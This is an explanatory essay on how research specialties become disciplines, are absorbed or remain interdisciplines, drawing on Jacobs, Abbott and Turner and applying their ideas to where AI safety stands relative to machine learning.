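# How New Research Specialties Become Disciplines or Are Absorbed, and Where AI Safety Stands

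## What a discipline is and what holds it together

An academic discipline is a field of study, such as chemistry, history or psychology, that has its own departments, degrees and job market at many universities. This arrangement is recent, even though many of the subjects are old. The sociologist Jerry Jacobs found that in 1936 the typical American sociology department had one professor, and that economics and mathematics departments were usually no bigger ("Dynamic Disciplines," in *In Defense of Disciplines*, 2013). Departments in which dozens of colleagues each pursue a narrow line of research appeared only after the Second World War. Since then researchers have founded many new fields, but few have become disciplines, and sociologists have proposed several explanations for why only some do. AI safety, the study of how to prevent harm from artificial intelligence, is a young field whose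 place inside or outside universities is still unsettled.

New fields start small, as specialties. A specialty is a group of researchers who work on the same problems and read and cite one another, with or without a department of their own. *The Social and Epistemic Organization of Scientific Work* (Hackett, Parker and colleagues, 2017) describes how one usually forms. Researchers in several places take up similar problems without knowing of each other, then discover their common interest through papers scattered across journals. They begin to correspond, meet and argue, and slowly agree on which problems matter, what the terms mean and which techniques to trust. A new instrument, a new use for existing knowledge or the attention of an influential group outside science may start this process.

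The study of population shows how a specialty differs from the larger units around it. Suppose a researcher studies why people have fewer children than their grandparents did. Her specialty is the few hundred other people who work on falling birth rates and whose papers she reads. Her wider field is demography, which draws on sociology, economics and public health. Demography has scholarly associations, conferences and respected journals, but in the United States Jacobs found no undergraduate degrees in it, no stand-alone departments and only a handful of doctoral programmes. That makes it an interdiscipline, a field that draws on several disciplines and has some institutions of its own but not a full job market. So her doctorate may well be in sociology, which is a discipline. She may work in a sociology department, the unit of a single university that appoints and promotes her and assigns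 her courses to teach. She may also have a desk at a population research centre, where she shares data and grants with economists and epidemiologists. If the grants run out, the centre may close, but she will keep her post in the sociology department.

Large research universities often have more such centres than departments. They are convenient places to put outside money and bring people together around a problem. But interdisciplinary units typically lack control over the hiring of professors, according to Jacobs's summary of the book, *New book — In Defense of Disciplines*.

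Many people have tried to define a discipline by its ideas instead. Krishnan (2009), in *What Are Academic Disciplines?*, lists six marks: an object of study, a body of specialist knowledge, theories to organise it, a technical language, methods suited to the object, and institutions such as departments, taught subjects and professional associations. Not every discipline has all six. English literature has no agreed method or stable object, yet nobody doubts that it is a discipline. Krishnan thinks the institutions may matter most, because through them a field passes from one generation to the next. Jacobs drops the intellectual marks and counts degrees and departments. In 2009 more than 800 American colleges and universities offered a bachelor's degree in physics and only 119 offered one in astronomy or astrophysics, so he ranks astronomy, one of the oldest sciences, as the less established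 discipline. Where to put the threshold is a matter of choice, but the count shows that a field's intellectual standing and institutional strength can differ, so a new field with excellent ideas cannot assume that departments will follow.

### Three controls

Researchers retire, so a field survives only if others replace them. Decisions about hiring, degrees, and publication determine whether that happens and on whose terms.

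Hiring matters because a professorship is a long commitment, and its holder will help to choose the next professor. When the posts in a field go only to people with a doctorate in that field, its students have jobs to apply for and its members decide among themselves what makes a good candidate. A demographer who applies to a sociology department, by contrast, has to persuade sociologists that her work is both good and useful to sociology. A sensible applicant will learn this early and choose her topics accordingly, so sociologists can influence what demographers study without intending to. Even after being hired, Jacobs points out, researchers in a shared department may answer to a chair from the neighbouring field who lacks the contacts to judge a letter of recommendation or to solicit letters for a tenure case.

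A field uses degrees to set what newcomers must know before they count as qualified. A doctoral programme gives every entrant the same grounding, which later lets them judge one another's work by common standards. Undergraduate degrees bring in students, and universities allot teaching posts partly by enrolment. Physics has prestige and decades of federal money, but few undergraduates major in it. In Jacobs's sample of 383 American colleges and universities, 70 per cent offered a physics degree but only 45 per cent had a separate physics department. The gap was wider in biochemistry. Of the 147 institutions in the sample that offered a biochemistry degree, only about a fifth had a biochemistry department. At the rest, chemists or biologists ran the degree, alone or jointly. When another field's department runs the degree, a new field gains students but doesn't decide who teaches them.

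Third, editors and referees decide which papers count as contributions. Hiring and promotion committees then rely on the published record because few of their members can assess every candidate's work directly. A field with its own journals can apply its own standards and reward work on its own problems. Researchers who must publish in an older discipline's journals have to satisfy referees who may find those problems marginal.

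Publication is the easiest of the three to obtain. A few dozen committed people can found a journal, whereas a new degree needs a university's consent and a job market needs the consent of many universities. When Jacobs examined translational medicine, which tries to turn laboratory findings into treatments, it had journals, learned societies and well-funded centres, including an institute at the University of Pennsylvania with over 800 investigators, but he found no departments or doctoral programmes. He concludes that journals, conferences and prizes are attractive extras, and that an independent discipline "cannot exist without an enclosed employment loop rooted in majors and departments". That conclusion follows partly from his definition, which already makes departments and degrees the test. A theorist who starts from scientific reputation, as Richard Whitley does, will give editors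 and referees much more weight.

### Where a new field can end up

A field has autonomy when its own members decide who enters it, who gets its jobs and whose work it publishes. Communications, the study of media and persuasion, has come close to this in the United States. Its first teachers held degrees in other subjects, since hardly anyone had a doctorate in communications. The number of bachelor's degrees in the subject then rose from about 10,000 in 1971 to nearly 77,000 in 2008, and doctoral programmes began to supply the teachers. By 2004, nearly 70 per cent of those who taught communications had a doctorate in it, according to the survey data that Jacobs uses.

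Absorption is the opposite case, in which an older discipline takes over the decisions and often the new field's methods and topics too. Public opinion research was largely absorbed. In the twentieth century, social scientists worked out how to estimate what a whole population thinks by questioning a small representative sample, and in 1947 the specialists founded an American association. But they never acquired departments, undergraduate degrees or doctorates of their own. Meanwhile, sociologists, political scientists and psychologists adopted surveys, and two newer fields, communications and marketing, built on them.

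Few specialties have had more influence on how social scientists work than public opinion research, even though professors with a doctorate in the subject are hard to find. Absorption can go further, until nobody describes themselves by a specialty's old name and every student in the larger discipline learns its methods. The group has then ended, but it has not failed, because its ideas have succeeded. However, the larger discipline will keep what serves its own questions, and a problem that mattered a great deal to the founders may drop out because the discipline's members never cared about it.

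Many fields remain interdisciplines for decades. Demography has its own journals and meetings but few doctoral programmes, while biochemistry has plenty of degrees but few separate departments. Some interdisciplines do become disciplines, as communications did, but demography has been a respected field for generations without becoming one. Long survival as an interdiscipline should therefore count as an outcome in its own right.

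A field can also live outside universities if someone else will train and pay its members. Psychoanalysis has done so for a century, largely through private institutes that teach and certify analysts. Government agencies and international bodies employ demographers, so demography does not depend only on universities. Some fields disappear when their members retire or move on and no students replace them. These outcomes can overlap, and none has to be permanent. A field may be autonomous in one country and part of a larger department in another, and, judging by physics, even an old discipline can lose its separate departments when enrolments are low.

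Scholars argue about who belongs in a discipline. Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, called this boundary work. People describe science in whatever way includes them and excludes their rivals. They do it to move into another group's field, to expel competitors as amateurs or pseudo-scientists, or to keep outsiders from regulating them. Gieryn wrote mainly about the border between science and everything else, but he expected the same tactics between disciplines and specialties. One of his cases is phrenology, which claimed to read character from the shape of the skull. In early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, anatomists argued that its theories were too vague to test and that its supporters appealed to popular opinion rather than expert judgment. The phrenologist George Combe was denied a university chair and could not form a section in the British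 Association for the Advancement of Science. Physiological psychologists nevertheless adopted some phrenological ideas without accepting the phrenologists. It is hard to say how much the arguments themselves achieved, since the anatomists already held posts at the city's medical school and the phrenologists did not.

### AI safety and machine learning

Machine learning is the branch of computer science that builds systems which learn from data. To make a spam filter, for example, a programmer collects messages that people have already sorted, and an algorithm adjusts the numerical settings of a model until its answers match theirs, so nobody has to write rules for recognising spam. The language models behind today's chatbots are built with the same basic approach on a vastly larger scale. The discipline is computer science, which has most of the departments and degrees, but machine learning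 is the part of it closest to AI safety and the most likely to absorb it. In most sciences, a conference talk is a preview and the journal article is the real publication. Machine learning researchers instead submit full papers to a few large annual conferences, where referees review them, and an accepted paper counts as finished work. They also post preprints, papers that anyone can read online before or without peer review, and colleagues often read and cite these long before a conference has made its decision.

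AI safety is research meant to prevent harm from AI systems, especially severe harm from advanced ones. Some researchers test whether a model could help with a cyberattack or deceive the people who supervise it. Others look for training methods that make a system pursue what its designers intend, a problem known as alignment, or study a model's internal computations to explain its behavior. Others design safeguards in case training goes wrong, or study law and policy. People disagree about how much of this work counts as AI safety. Much of the technical work applies machine learning methods to machine learning systems, so the two fields share tools and often people, and differ mainly in which problems they prioritize. Some people in AI safety took an early interest in how new fields become established. Muehlhauser (2014) interviewed a sociologist on the subject in *Scott Frickel on intellectual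 movements*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety non-profit.

*A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements* (Frickel and Gross, 2005) treats a new field as something like a political movement and asks under what social conditions such movements emerge, gain prestige and become stable. Andrew Abbott starts from the competition between groups of experts for control over kinds of work, and he holds that the national job market and the departments of each university together keep the existing disciplines in place. Stephen Turner sees a discipline as above all a closed market for jobs, while Whitley focuses on who controls scientific reputations. These theorists could all accept most of the description given so far, but they disagree about what decides whether a new field becomes autonomous, is absorbed, or ends up somewhere else.

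## Andrew Abbott on how groups of experts win, share or lose work

The sociologist Andrew Abbott first studied how psychiatry emerged as a profession, and from that case he built a general theory of how groups of experts compete. In *The System of Professions* (1988), he started with the work experts do, then asked who else wants to do it and what happens to nearby groups when one group takes it over. Earlier studies had mostly described a profession's associations, schools and licences.

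Abbott defines a profession as an occupation that uses abstract knowledge to solve particular people's problems. His book's examples include lawyers, librarians, doctors and the clergy. He left out university scholars, partly because he feared readers would accuse him of navel-gazing, and wrote about them later. Applying the book to research specialties therefore extends it beyond its original cases. But scholars also claim certain problems as their own, and a new specialty often starts with problems that an older discipline already claims.

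### Diagnosis, inference and treatment

Suppose a man drinks so much that he loses his job. A priest may see this as a sin, a judge as an offence and a doctor as an illness. The problem has a physical side, since alcohol will damage his liver whichever of them is right, but that damage doesn't determine which expert he should see.

Abbott divides what an expert does with such a case into diagnosis, inference and treatment. In diagnosis, the doctor collects the facts that medicine counts as relevant, sets aside others such as the man's debts or prayers, and places the man in a category. Treatment is the response that goes with that category. Inference is the reasoning that connects diagnosis to treatment, and the doctor needs it most when one diagnosis allows several treatments or when the usual treatment has failed.

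A group's hold on its work depends a good deal on how much inference the work requires. If every diagnosis led to one obvious treatment, a clerk with a manual could do the job. *The system of professions*, a 2019 review that shares the title of Abbott's book, gives a similar example from libraries. Cataloguing was an esoteric skill until librarians turned it into written rules, which allowed lower-ranking clerical staff to do it. Relying too much on inference is also risky, because experts who can never explain how they reached a conclusion will struggle to persuade anyone to trust them.

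### Whom a group has to persuade

Abbott calls the link between a group and its work "jurisdiction". In practice, this means the group's recognised control over that work. Recognition can come from the public, the law, or people in the workplace.

Public opinion brings a group clients and prestige. Legislatures and courts can also forbid everyone else to do the work or charge for it. A law reserving the auditing of AI systems for licensed auditors would do this. Such a monopoly is hard to dislodge, and rivals may have little left to attack except the ideas behind it. In the workplace, the boundaries between groups are much less clear, because whoever is present and competent tends to do the work. English solicitors relied heavily on managing clerks, who had no legal qualification. By one estimate, there were about five clerks for each solicitor in 1939.

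A group can win over one audience and make little impression on another. *Jurisdictional Conflicts* (Abbott, 1986), an article drawn from the same research as the book, describes the national agreements that American lawyers reached with seven competing occupations between 1937 and 1944, including debt collectors, estate agents and accountants. Lawyers generally considered these agreements their main achievements in dealing with other professions. Abbott gave them little attention because the other occupations had done the same, at least at state level. Lawyers in New York and Pennsylvania had to negotiate repeatedly with bankers and credit men. He concluded that the national agreements concerned legal and public standing and had little to do with what people did at work. Universities may be similar, since founding a department for a new field doesn't stop researchers in older departments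 from working on its problems.

### Why abstract knowledge matters

Abbott writes that many occupations fight over turf, but only professions expand "by using abstract knowledge to annex new areas". Doctors, for example, can extend the general idea of disease to drinking, sadness or a child who won't sit still. When they succeed, a problem that once belonged to a priest or a schoolteacher becomes a medical one. A plumber may be as skilled as a surgeon, but that skill applies only to pipes. Abbott admits that his theory produces his definition of a profession. This makes the claim partly circular, since an occupation that never expands in this way doesn't count as a profession.

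Abstraction also helps a group defend its work. A group with a general theory can redescribe its tasks when technology or a competitor threatens the old ones, but a group that knows only a technique has no fallback once somebody automates it or writes a manual for it.

Much of this abstract knowledge comes from universities. Academics work out its foundations and show that it is logical and rigorous, which reassures the public that practitioners know what they are doing. This often makes people too confident in practitioners' judgments. Patients, for example, tend to assume that a prescription is as certain as the result of a clinical trial, although the doctor may be making an educated guess. A rival who wants the doctor's work therefore has a reason to begin by challenging the research behind it, so competition for jobs can lead to arguments about theory.

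One of Abbott's longer case studies covers the American clergy and ends under the heading "The Clergy Surrender". In the mid-nineteenth century, people with griefs, fears or unhappy marriages might well have gone to a minister. Neurologists, psychiatrists and psychotherapists later offered their own explanations of such troubles, and ministers who wanted to counsel people well began to study psychology. By doing so they conceded that psychology was the right way to understand these troubles, which made it hard to argue that people should see a minister first.

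If the same reasoning holds for research, a specialty with general ideas should be able to move into new problems, and one that knows a lot about a single problem should be vulnerable to neighbouring fields with more general methods. Public opinion research does not fit this reasoning well, because older disciplines absorbed it even though its sampling methods were very general. General methods evidently protect a group only if it can also control who uses them.

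### How disputes end

Abbott calls the outcome of a dispute over jurisdiction a settlement. He distinguishes six kinds, including outright victory, and most of them leave both groups with something.

| Settlement | Who controls what | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Full control | One group does the work and its rivals withdraw | American psychotherapists took over personal troubles from the clergy |
| Subordination | One group directs the work and another carries out part of it | Doctors directed nurses in hospitals |
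| Division of labour | Each group controls a different part of the work | American accountants prepared tax returns and lawyers argued tax cases in court |
| Intellectual control | One group keeps authority over the theory while others practise too | Mid-twentieth-century psychiatrists claimed authority over the theory of psychotherapy, which psychologists and social workers also practised |
| Advisory control | One group may interpret or comment on work that another controls | Hospital chaplains helped patients to make sense of treatment that doctors directed |
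| Division by client | Groups do similar work for different people | In eighteenth-century England physicians treated the rich and apothecaries treated most other patients |

A settlement may last for generations, but it remains open to challenge. Where professions have divided the same work by client, one that has trained more people than it can employ may try to end the division and serve everyone itself, as medicine has done from time to time in primary care. This is easier than expanding into a wholly new kind of work because people already accept that the work is medical. For new work, doctors would first have to persuade people to see the problem differently.

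Settlements also vary from one kind of work to another within the same country. In *On Comparative Methodologies, or, How Professional Ecologies Vary*, Blok (2020) reports on research that followed several Danish professions from the 1990s onward. Doctors still largely directed nurses in preventing diseases linked to diet and exercise. Engineers and landscape architects adapting cities to heavier rain and flooding depended on each other more equally. Both kinds of work were fairly new, so the hierarchy between doctors and nurses seems to have carried over from older work, while the engineers and architects had no comparable hierarchy.

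Universities have rough equivalents of most of these settlements, although this comparison is an inference and does not come from Abbott's book. Absorption resembles full control by the older discipline. Biochemists are subordinate when chemists run the biochemistry degree and decide who teaches it. Two departments that share a research centre have divided the labour. A discipline that leaves a practical problem to a new field but keeps authority over the theory would have intellectual control. Asking only whether a new field became independent misses these differences. They matter to the field's members, who may be better off in a subordinate field with steady jobs than in an independent one that cannot pay them.

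### Gains and losses among neighbours

Two groups cannot both have full control of the same work. If one expands, another has to give something up, find different work or accept less than full control. A group may also leave work behind when something better comes along, and its neighbours can then take over the old work unopposed. Abbott therefore treats the professions as a system, in which a change in one affects others. The first change often comes from outside, for instance from a new machine or a new kind of organisation. Microfilm and then computers threatened librarians, but the growth of schools gave them the new post of school librarian.

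The article on lawyers is Abbott's most detailed attempt to measure such competition. He read the records of English lawyers from 1870 to 1940 and of lawyers in New York and Pennsylvania from 1910 to 1950, and counted their complaints about unqualified people doing legal work. The American lawyers complained mainly about corporations, and the English lawyers mainly about the state. Abbott's explanation starts with the order in which large organisations developed. Giant companies grew up early in America, whereas in England the government became involved in daily life first and very large firms came later.

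English solicitors earned a large part of their living from transferring property between owners, and a government register of who owned what would have made much of that work unnecessary. "I regard any approach to the registration of land as a public calamity," one English lawyer declared in 1897. His alarm is understandable, since an official inquiry in 1968 found that land and property still took up about 56 per cent of English solicitors' productive time. Among the Chicago lawyers in a later American survey, the figure was 17 per cent, and corporate business accounted for 45 per cent. A register that removed property work could therefore ruin many English solicitors but hardly affect a corporate lawyer in Chicago.

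*Jurisdictional Conflicts* acknowledges that complaints are imperfect evidence. The same person may be listed as an accountant in one record and a debt collector in another, and the American committees often accused competitors without specifying what they had done. A group can also lose work with little protest. In 1892 the president of the Law Society, the solicitors' association, observed that the merchants of the City of London had practically abandoned the High Court. They found it slow and expensive, so they took their disputes to private arbitrators who, he said, knew little law. Abbott found little sign that lawyers attacked the arbitrators. Looking only for open conflict would miss this loss, and may also miss losses in academic fields whose students or research topics leave a few at a time.

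In Abbott's model, contests over work are likely to arise when a group has too many members for its work, when tasks have become routine, or when nobody controls a new problem. The 2019 review objects that the theory has a great many variables and no rule for weighing them, so a reader can tell where the next contest will arise but not who will win it. The objection is fair, because a historian can always find afterwards that the winner had more useful abstractions or better allies.

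### Linked ecologies

The 1988 book treats universities and governments mainly as audiences for the professions' claims. Abbott revised this in his 2005 article "Linked Ecologies", arguing that legislators and professors have their own rivals and ambitions and will support a profession's claim only if it helps them too. He therefore describes the professions, the universities and politics as separate ecologies, each consisting of a set of actors, a set of positions, and the relation between the two. Among the professions, the actors are groups such as doctors and lawyers, the positions are kinds of work, and jurisdiction relates the groups to the work. In a university, academics compete for students, posts and subjects.

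He proposes two ways in which events in one ecology affect another. One is a hinge, an issue or strategy that works in both at once. His detailed examples concern medical licensing in nineteenth-century New York and England, where doctors needed politicians to pass laws for them. Licensing could appeal to doctors because it kept out competitors, but politicians also had to see some advantage in it, and they did not always see one. In 1844, New York's legislature removed most penalties for unlicensed practice. England's Medical Act of 1858 set up an official register of qualified practitioners but did not ban others from treating patients, so doctors got only part of what many of them wanted.

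American law schools are a plainer example from universities. In the early twentieth century, established lawyers felt threatened by accountants, cheap legal services and newcomers to the profession. The law schools' association campaigned for a rule that nobody could practise without a law degree. Lawyers who supported the rule gained status and faced less competition, and the law schools gained students who had to enrol. The alliance probably held because neither side had to sacrifice anything for the other.

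An avatar is an attempt to set up a copy, or colony, of an actor from one ecology in another. Abbott's four cases link the professions and the universities. One is computer science, the parent discipline of machine learning. By the 1950s many people programmed computers for companies, laboratories and government agencies, but they had no university department of their own. They came from mathematics, engineering and other fields, and learned largely on the job. In 1962 Purdue University opened what is usually considered the first American computer science department. The Association for Computing Machinery, a society of computing researchers and practitioners, published a model undergraduate curriculum in 1968. The computing occupation now had a counterpart inside universities that could award degrees and train its own teachers.

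The counterpart had to survive among mathematicians and engineers, however, where professors build careers on publications rather than on running business systems. The 1968 curriculum was heavily mathematical. Employers complained that it prepared students poorly for work on payroll and stock control, and business schools built up separate degrees in information systems. Abbott's definition leaves open whether an avatar will keep serving the group it copies. The history of computer science suggests that it may not, because its professors depend on other professors for jobs and reputation. The professors gained a discipline, but working programmers gained much less control over who could do their job, and American employers have never needed a licensed computer scientist to write software.

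The other three cases show how varied such copies can be:

- Criminal justice gave police work a place in universities. From 1968 the American federal government paid for many police officers to attend college, and degree programmes in the subject multiplied.
- Clinical psychology carried a university discipline into the treatment of patients. After the Second World War the Veterans Administration needed people to treat former soldiers and paid for psychologists' training, which gave psychiatrists a strong competitor.
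- Applied economics carried economists into consulting and government policy, where officials and companies pay for their advice.

Outside money paid for much of the growth in at least the first two of these cases, so a field's own ideas cannot fully explain why it grows. The four cases also suggest that the outside world is not simply a threat to academic independence. Economists, for example, gained influence outside universities while keeping control of their own departments.

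### A discipline without outside work

The sociologist Eric Lybeck has used Abbott's theory to ask what happens to a discipline that controls no work outside the university. He calls this condition "ajurisdiction" and argues that sociology suffers from it. Economists advise governments and psychologists treat patients, but people don't routinely take any kind of practical problem to sociologists. In his view, sociology has become a "remainder discipline", a collection of topics that economists, political scientists and legal scholars did not want.

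Abbott thinks much of modern social science began in German law faculties. Americans who studied in Germany brought it home, but existing law schools made it hard to teach as part of law, so most universities put it in the arts and sciences. It also competed with older groups such as the American Social Science Association, a club founded in Boston in 1865, where lawyers, doctors, clergymen and reformers discussed drains, rents and the care of the insane. University scholars gradually broke away and founded separate associations for history, economics, political science and finally, in 1905, sociology. At the University of Chicago, the economists and political scientists took the better-defined subjects, and the sociologists took much of what remained.

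Sociologists still had chances to acquire outside work. Yale's law school assigned two of them, Dorothy Swaine Thomas and Emma Corstvet, to studies of business failures and of the compensation that car accident victims received. The collaboration disappointed the sociologists, who found that the lawyers distorted the figures to support the reforms they wanted. When the federal government expanded under Franklin Roosevelt in the 1930s, sociologists were among the last to take the new jobs. They were busy establishing sociology as a rigorous science and kept their distance from practical affairs. Meanwhile, lawyers were recovering control over questions of law and reform. Conservative lawyers in the American Law Institute published authoritative summaries of existing law that left out most findings from social research about its effects.

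Lybeck thinks that outside work pushes a discipline towards agreement. Someone who advises a finance ministry has to give an answer, and a discipline whose members do this regularly will settle on common methods and marginalise dissenters. Sociologists face less of this pressure, so their schools of thought multiply. That is plausible, but governments may instead have hired economists because economists already agreed on so much. Lybeck says he aims to illustrate a concept, not necessarily to prove it, and he mostly leaves implicit the comparison with economics that would test it.

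Even if he is right about the fragmentation, sociology has kept its departments, doctorates and journals for more than a century. A discipline can apparently survive with very little control over work outside universities, and Abbott attributes this to how universities organise departments and academic jobs.

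## Abbott and Stephen Turner on why departments outlast new fields

Students at large American universities could major in history, economics, English or chemistry in 1920, and they still can. In *Chaos of Disciplines* (2001), a book mainly about the social sciences, Abbott asks why this list has changed so little while research has changed so much. Biologists have rearranged their departments several times, but he finds that departments in the humanities and social sciences have changed little since the early twentieth century, apart from the addition of linguistics and comparative literature.

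Abbott thinks departments last because they have two roles. A history department hires professors and teaches students for one university. It is also one of hundreds of employers in a national job market for people with doctorates in history. Abbott calls this dual institutionalization. Together the departments make up the job market, which gives each university a reason to keep its history department.

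Suppose a university president merges history, economics and political science into a School of Human Affairs. A few years later, the school's first doctoral students look for work. Other universities advertise posts in history or economics, and their hiring committees already have forty applicants with doctorates in those subjects. The committees may not know what a doctorate in human affairs covers, and they have little reason to find out. Good students hear about this and apply elsewhere. Each university therefore has a strong reason not to go first, even if all of them would prefer such a school.

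In 2009 Mark Taylor, a professor of religion at Columbia, proposed something close to this in the *New York Times*. He wanted universities to replace permanent departments with temporary programmes on problems such as water, and to replace tenure with seven-year contracts. The intellectual history blog S-USIH (2009) dismissed these ideas as "crackpot solutions". Crooked Timber's *department and punish* (2009) quoted another critic, who said they would not know how to judge someone with such a degree and might fail to convince an accrediting agency. In that job market, the critic would not take the chance. The post added that abolishing departments would not abolish disciplines. Chemists in a water programme would presumably still read chemistry journals and apply for jobs as chemists.

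Universities can experiment on a smaller scale. Arizona State University opened a college that has no departments and awards degrees that combine disciplines, according to Axios' *Colleges are upending majors* (2019). But its other colleges still offer ordinary majors in subjects such as history and physics, so the university has not left the system.

Undergraduate teaching also keeps departments in place. Most American students must choose a major, and the majors largely match the departments. Even a college with no doctoral students needs someone to teach its history majors, and it will usually look for someone with a doctorate in history. Historians therefore have many more possible employers than the research universities alone. *Andrew Abbott, "The Context of Disciplines"* (2014), a seminar post on the book's central chapter, highlights Abbott's remark that nobody has seriously questioned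 this system on educational grounds.

Abbott traces the arrangement to American conditions. The country had many universities and no central authority over them, so professors who moved between universities needed a label that every university recognised. Academic jobs were also growing faster than they ever have since, and professional schools had begun to require a first degree from applicants. Brint et al. (2012) note in *The Market Model and Growth and Decline of Academic Fields* that departments of this kind were an American invention that spread only slowly to Europe and Asia. The argument may therefore fit other countries less well. For example, a ministry that creates professorships could create a job market for a new field by decree.

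Menand (2010), in *The Marketplace of Ideas*, says the disciplines emerged between 1870 and 1915, which fits Abbott's account. Jacobs, however, dates their dominance only from the end of the Second World War.

Dual institutionalization is better at explaining why universities keep their departments than why they add so few. Opening a computer science department does not harm a university's history graduates. Computer science and communications became large disciplines during the century in which Abbott sees so little change. The difficulty for a new department is that its first graduates have nowhere to go unless other universities open similar departments at about the same time or employers outside universities want to hire them.

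### Why knowledge built around one problem loses

Abbott thinks that if universities kept their old departments and added new ones for problems such as poverty or ageing, the new ones would struggle because their knowledge would be harder to apply to other problems. An economist who understands how people respond to prices can apply this to rents, school fees or cigarettes. Abbott calls knowledge that is abstract enough to use in this way problem-portable. Someone trained in a programme on homelessness may know far more than the economist about hostels, evictions and mental illness. But if grants and public attention move to drug addiction, the economist can move with them, while the homelessness expert has to learn much of a new subject.

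There are also many problems, and they emerge and fade over time. A university with a department for each would have hundreds of tiny departments, some out of date before their first students graduated. A discipline's members can drop one problem and take up another without changing their degrees or the names of their departments.

Criminology is an awkward case for this claim. Criminologists study one problem, yet in the United States they have their own departments, majors and doctorates. Crime persists, and police forces, courts and prisons employ many of the graduates. Abbott could answer that crime is broad enough to count as a subject, but he would then need some measure of how broad a problem must be. Without one, anyone could decide whether a field studies a problem or a subject after seeing whether it became a discipline.

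He doesn't expect interdisciplinary work to disappear, and describes stable disciplines "surrounded by a perpetual hazy buzz of interdisciplinarity". Disciplines themselves produce this work, because few practical problems fit inside one discipline and researchers keep meeting colleagues from other departments who work on the same thing. Decades of demands for more interdisciplinary work have evidently not displaced the departments. The American Social Science Research Council began bringing disciplines together in the 1920s, when many departments were still young. In 1969 the social psychologist Donald Campbell was complaining about overlaps and gaps between disciplines, and Jacobs finds many of today's complaints already present in that debate.

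### How a discipline takes over ideas

Abbott has a separate argument about what happens to ideas. He thinks scholarly disagreements are like fractals, shapes whose parts resemble the whole, as a twig with side shoots resembles the branch it grew from. In fractal splitting, the same opposition returns inside each camp. Sociologists, for example, divide into those who count and those who interpret. Left to themselves, the counters will soon divide again, with some wanting bigger surveys and better statistics and others worrying about what the questions meant to the people who answered them. The interpreters will divide too, because some of them will want to sort their interviews into categories and count the results.

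It can also keep apart scholars who might be expected to work together. In the 1960s and 1970s, some American historians took up statistics to get away from narrative, while some sociologists turned to historical narrative to escape statistics. Abbott found that the two groups had surprisingly little to do with each other, even though they seemed to be converging. Each was mainly arguing with colleagues in its own discipline.

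When one camp in a discipline wins, it takes up the losing camp's ideas. Suppose, to simplify, that the counters win nearly all the posts. A young statistician who needs something new to say will find the interpreters' old question, what people mean by their answers, useful. She interviews people about how they understood a questionnaire, calls this the study of response error and publishes it in a statistical journal. Her colleagues now regard the interpreters' concern, under its new name, as part of their own work, but the interpreters do not get their posts back.

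A new specialty may be absorbed in the same way. If a discipline already contains a minority with similar interests, its members can take over the specialty's questions without hiring anyone from it or even noticing that they have borrowed from it. If the specialty's founders object to what the new version leaves out, they will do so from outside the discipline.

In an encyclopedia survey of theories of disciplines, the information scientist Hammarfelt cites Kurt Danziger's history of psychology. Danziger found that it was much easier for psychologists to annex fields such as personality and motivation than to integrate them intellectually, which left psychology fragmented. So a new field's members might gain posts in an older discipline while their ideas remain separate from it.

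Abbott takes his main cases from the social sciences, where his pattern is easiest to see. With enough ingenuity, one can describe almost any two schools of thought as the same old opposition, so it is hard to say what evidence would count against his claim. Natural scientists also settle some questions for good. Chemists, for example, have had no reason to bring back phlogiston, the substance their predecessors thought burning things gave off.

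### An invented example of hiring

An example with invented numbers makes the effect of the job market easier to see. A specialty has five departments of its own, but its members can also find work in an older discipline with 200 departments. Every department has twelve professors, each career lasts thirty years, and departments hire only to replace people who retire. One in ten of the older discipline's openings suits someone from the specialty.

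| | New field | Older discipline |
|---|---|---|
| Departments | 5 | 200 |
| Professors | 60 | 2,400 |
| Openings a year | 2 | 80 |
| Openings a year that suit the specialty | 2 | 8 |

The older discipline's professors therefore judge eight of every ten academic jobs open to the new field's students. A student choosing a thesis topic doesn't know which jobs will come up in four years. If she writes only for the specialty's journals, she has a strong case for two of the ten. A paper in one of the older discipline's journals helps with the other eight and probably doesn't hurt her chances at the two. The new field's professors may want it to be independent, but they also want their students to find jobs, so they will tell them to write for the older discipline's journals, which helps that discipline absorb the field.

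If departments are of equal size, the new field's share of the openings is 5 / (5 + 0.1 × 200), or one in five. It would need 20 departments to make the hiring decision for half of the openings, and 80 to make it for four in five. Competition increases the pressure. If each of the new field's 60 professors trains one PhD every three years, 20 people will finish each year for ten suitable openings, and the older discipline's own graduates will apply for eight of those.

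Growth would change the result, because opening a sixth department creates twelve posts at once, as many as retirements in the existing five provide in six years. A field that appears while universities are expanding therefore has a much better chance than one that must wait for retirements, although people with degrees in other subjects will have to fill many of its first posts. The example also assumes that the older discipline's committees judge by their own standards. If they defer to colleagues in the specialty, its students have less reason to adapt. Real job markets are less even than the example's, because a few prestigious departments train a large share of all professors.

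### Turner's cartels

The 2014 seminar post expressed doubt that Abbott had ruled out a simpler explanation, that disciplines last because their members protect themselves. Stephen Turner, a philosopher of social science, had already made a similar argument in a 2000 book chapter, "What Are Disciplines? And How Is Interdisciplinarity Different?" He calls disciplines cartels, the term for groups of firms that limit competition among themselves and try to keep others out. Turner argues that professors in a discipline train students, hire one another's graduates, and turn away applicants with the wrong degree.

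Turner's definition of a discipline follows from this. Most members must hold degrees with the same name and work in units that award those degrees. There must also be an "actual exchange of students" between universities. Five departments that hired one another's graduates could therefore be a very small discipline, but a single department that hired only its own graduates could not, however brilliant it was. Unlike Jacobs, Turner doesn't require a discipline to have departments at many universities, so astronomy would probably pass his test.

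This works without a formal agreement. A department that hires an outsider leaves one fewer post for the discipline's graduates, but other departments may still hire its own graduates, so each department has some temptation to cheat. Hiring committees mostly resist it, perhaps because an outsider may be unable to teach the standard courses or supervise the usual theses. Control over training also sustains the arrangement. In Harvard Magazine's *Professionalization in the academy* (2009), Louis Menand calls "the production of the producers" the most important function of the academic system, ahead of the production of knowledge.

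Turner's word "cartel" suggests that professors exclude outsiders for their own benefit. But a hiring committee might also favor candidates with the usual degree because it is a quick way to judge what they have learned, not because the committee wants to protect anyone. If committees regularly reject candidates who have the wrong degree but whose research and teaching are plainly as good as the others', Turner's explanation fits better.

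Abbott and Turner would both expect the five departments in the example to struggle, but they disagree about interdisciplinary work. Abbott sees it as a product of disciplines that cannot replace them. Turner thinks it belongs to a separate system with its own sources of support, and that it flourishes where researchers do not depend on students. A history department needs students to fill its courses and other departments to hire its graduates. A research institute with a government contract needs neither, so its director can hire a chemist, a biologist and an engineer without asking whether their degrees match. Oceanographers have often worked in such institutes.

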